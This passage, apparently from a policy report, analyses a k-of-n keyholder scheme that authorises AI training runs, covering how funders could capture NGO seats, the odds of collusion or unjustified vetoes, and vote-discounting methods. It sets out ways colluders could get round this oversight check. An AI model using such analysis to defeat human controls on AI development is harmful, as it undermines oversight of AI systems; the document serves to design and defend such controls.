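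The exiled group lost its registration after criticising its government. Three foreign funders provide 24%, 20% and 16% of its income, and about 2,000 small donors give the rest. None of the three has a key or a large stake in an AI company. The index is about 0.12, which is lower than for budget B. The panel ignores the foreign-agent label because officials named no foreign controller in their reasons for it. But the panel worries that officials could threaten the director's parents, who still live in the home country. The group instead puts forward its deputy director, who has no close relatives there, and the panel admits the group.

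The safety non-profit is a harder case. Three donors provide 25%, 25% and 20% of its income, and six others give 5% each. The index is 0.18 if all nine count separately. The three large donors all own shares in the same AI developer, and treating them as one interest raises the index to about 0.5. The non-profit is far over the 10% cap. But shareholders don't always think alike, and these three may want AI development to slow down even if it costs them money. The panel may be rejecting an independent organisation that understands training runs better than the other three applicants.

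It could instead admit the non-profit and make it abstain from any vote on that developer's workloads. But under a k-of-n rule, abstaining has the same effect as refusing, so a substitute would have to vote in the non-profit's place. Abstaining would also be impractical for votes on general chip rules, which affect every developer. It would be safer to deny the non-profit a seat and let it advise the NGOs that hold keys, provided they have other advisers too.

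The membership association fails the 10% cap when the auditor checks who pays its members' fees. It represents 200,000 engineers and gets 94% of its income from their equal annual fees. Three AI companies and chipmakers pay the fees for 90,000 members who work for them, which comes to about 42% of the association's income. The association could apply again if those members started paying for themselves.

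Even then, the panel would have to look at how the association elects its board. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes how low turnout gives power to organised minorities in online organisations whose members vote with digital tokens. If half the tokens go unused, large holders with 12.6% of all tokens can defeat a proposal that the other voters favour by two to one. At the same turnout, a bloc of just over 25,000 association members could do the same. The 90,000 company employees would be more than enough if their employers could tell them how to vote.

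### How many captured seats it takes

If a run needs signatures from k of n seats, NGOs can block it by themselves only if they have at least n − k + 1 honest seats. In the nine-seat example, governments and companies hold six keys, NGOs hold three, and a run needs seven signatures. All three NGOs must refuse to sign to block a run, so they can no longer do it by themselves if one of them is captured.

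The calculations below assume that the six governments and companies all want the same run, that honest NGOs refuse it, that captured NGOs sign whatever the colluders want, and that each NGO seat has a 10% chance of capture, independent of the others. Nobody has measured that chance, so the comparison between designs is more reliable than any single figure.

With three NGO seats, the chance that all three are honest is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. The check therefore fails 27% of the time. Now add two NGO seats, making 11 keyholders, and require nine signatures. Blocking still takes three refusals, but the six colluders now need three captured NGOs instead of one. The chance of at least three captures among five is the sum of three terms:

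- exactly three: 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.0081
- exactly four: 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 = 0.00045
- all five: 0.1⁵ = 0.00001.

This comes to about 0.9%. If each seat's chance of capture doubled to 20%, the risk would rise to 5.8% with 11 keyholders and 49% with nine, so the larger group would still be much safer.

Most of the improvement disappears if the NGOs share funders. In the table, each funder has a 10% chance of controlling all the NGOs it supports, and different funders act independently.

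| How the five NGOs share funders | Chance of at least three captured seats |
|---|---|
| Five separate funders | 0.9% |
| Two funders with two NGOs each, one with one | 2.8% |
| One funder with three NGOs, two with one each | 10% |
| One funder with all five | 10% |

A funder of three NGOs is as dangerous as a funder of all five, because capturing three is enough, so the third rule limits each funder to two. Even a small chance of a hidden link matters. If there were a 1% chance that one government secretly controlled all five NGOs, and each otherwise had an independent 10% risk of capture, the chance of at least three being captured would be about 1.8%, twice as high as without the link.

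The 10% may also be too low for small NGOs. *DAO Decentralization* (2023) shows that giving small voters more weight can make bribery cheaper because they may accept smaller bribes, although they may ask for more once their votes matter. A four-person NGO with a key would be in a similar position, and an attacker could concentrate on the three weakest NGOs. Fábrega and colleagues also find that the risk of widespread bribery rises as voting power becomes more evenly spread, so adding seats doesn't replace vetting.

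Captured NGOs can do harm by refusing to sign as well as by signing. With 11 keyholders and nine signatures needed, any three captured seats could block every run, including useful ones. If one outsider controlled all the captured seats, the chance of such a block would be about 0.9%, compared with 0.1% in the nine-seat design, where all three NGOs would have to be captured. Adding NGO seats therefore makes a bad approval much less likely but an unjustified veto somewhat more likely. A government that already held one key would need only two captured NGOs to block every run, and the chance that at least two of the five are captured is about 8%.

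The designers can't remove this danger without also weakening honest NGOs, because a chip can't distinguish an honest refusal from a bought one. They could limit the damage, for example by letting a majority of keyholders extend existing chip rules when a few refuse to sign new ones, as Aarne and Petrie propose.

Suspending a keyholder also makes collusion easier. Suppose the panel suspends one of the five NGOs and the scheme falls back to eight signatures out of ten. Blocking still takes three refusals, but the six colluders now need to capture only two of the other four NGOs. Their chance of doing so is about 5%, six times the usual risk. Colluders could therefore gain from a false complaint even if the panel later rejected it. The scheme should have substitutes ready, drawn by the same lottery, so that a suspended seat is never empty.

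### Discounting votes that tend to agree

A scheme could admit linked NGOs but give their votes less weight, instead of limiting how many seats they hold. Ohlhaver and colleagues propose this for online communities whose members hold digital records of their memberships and credentials. If many people who share affiliations support a proposal, one person may be operating several accounts. Even if the voters are all real, they are more likely to share a bias or make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people with different affiliations.

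Quadratic funding is a method of adding subsidies to private donations. It takes the square root of each gift, adds the roots and squares the total to set the amount a project receives. Ten people who give $1 each raise $100 for a project, of which $90 is subsidy, while one person who gives $10 gets no subsidy. The formula favours wide support, so ten colleagues who coordinate can exploit it. The remedy is to add their gifts together before taking the root, so that they count as one donor of $10 and get no subsidy.

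A second formula deals with partial overlap. Each pair of people has a correlation score s, based on the share of their affiliations they have in common. In a group of five with equal scores, each person's weight w satisfies w + 4sw = 1. If they share every affiliation, s is 1 and each gets a weight of one fifth. If they share half, each gets one third. Ohlhaver and colleagues call this a first attempt that doubtless has vulnerabilities. One is that when gifts are pooled by affiliation, failing to recognise a single colluding group can lead to unlimited losses. Similarly, missing a shared controller would defeat a limit on seats.

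Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform for open-source software and other public goods, uses a related method. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025) reports that organisers chose this method, alone or blended with the older formula, for 32 of 38 funding rounds, which gave out about $4 million. All eight volunteer organisers interviewed for the paper thought the method distributed money better. But Gitcoin had little information about its donors, so the method groups them by the projects they support. One organiser objected that this penalises donors who reach the same conclusion independently.

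That objection would be serious for keyholders, because five honest NGOs that all refuse dangerous runs will have voting records much like those of five NGOs taking orders from the same person. Fábrega and colleagues treat voters with closely aligned interests as a single bloc, and they too estimate those interests partly from past votes. The people running a keyholder scheme should look for financial and leadership links between NGOs, and use voting records only to decide where to look more closely.

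Discounting also works badly with a fixed number of signatures. Suppose five NGOs share a funder and their votes together count as one, while the six governments and companies keep one vote each, for a total of seven. If a run still needs nine votes, nobody can start one. If it needs six or fewer, the governments and companies can approve it without the NGOs. If it needs all seven, the NGOs have a joint veto, but so does each government and company.

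It is therefore better to deal with links between keyholders before anyone votes. For example, if two foundations that each fund two NGO keyholders merged, the new foundation would be tied to four seats. Two of the NGOs would then have to find other funders within the grace period or give up their keys to substitutes.
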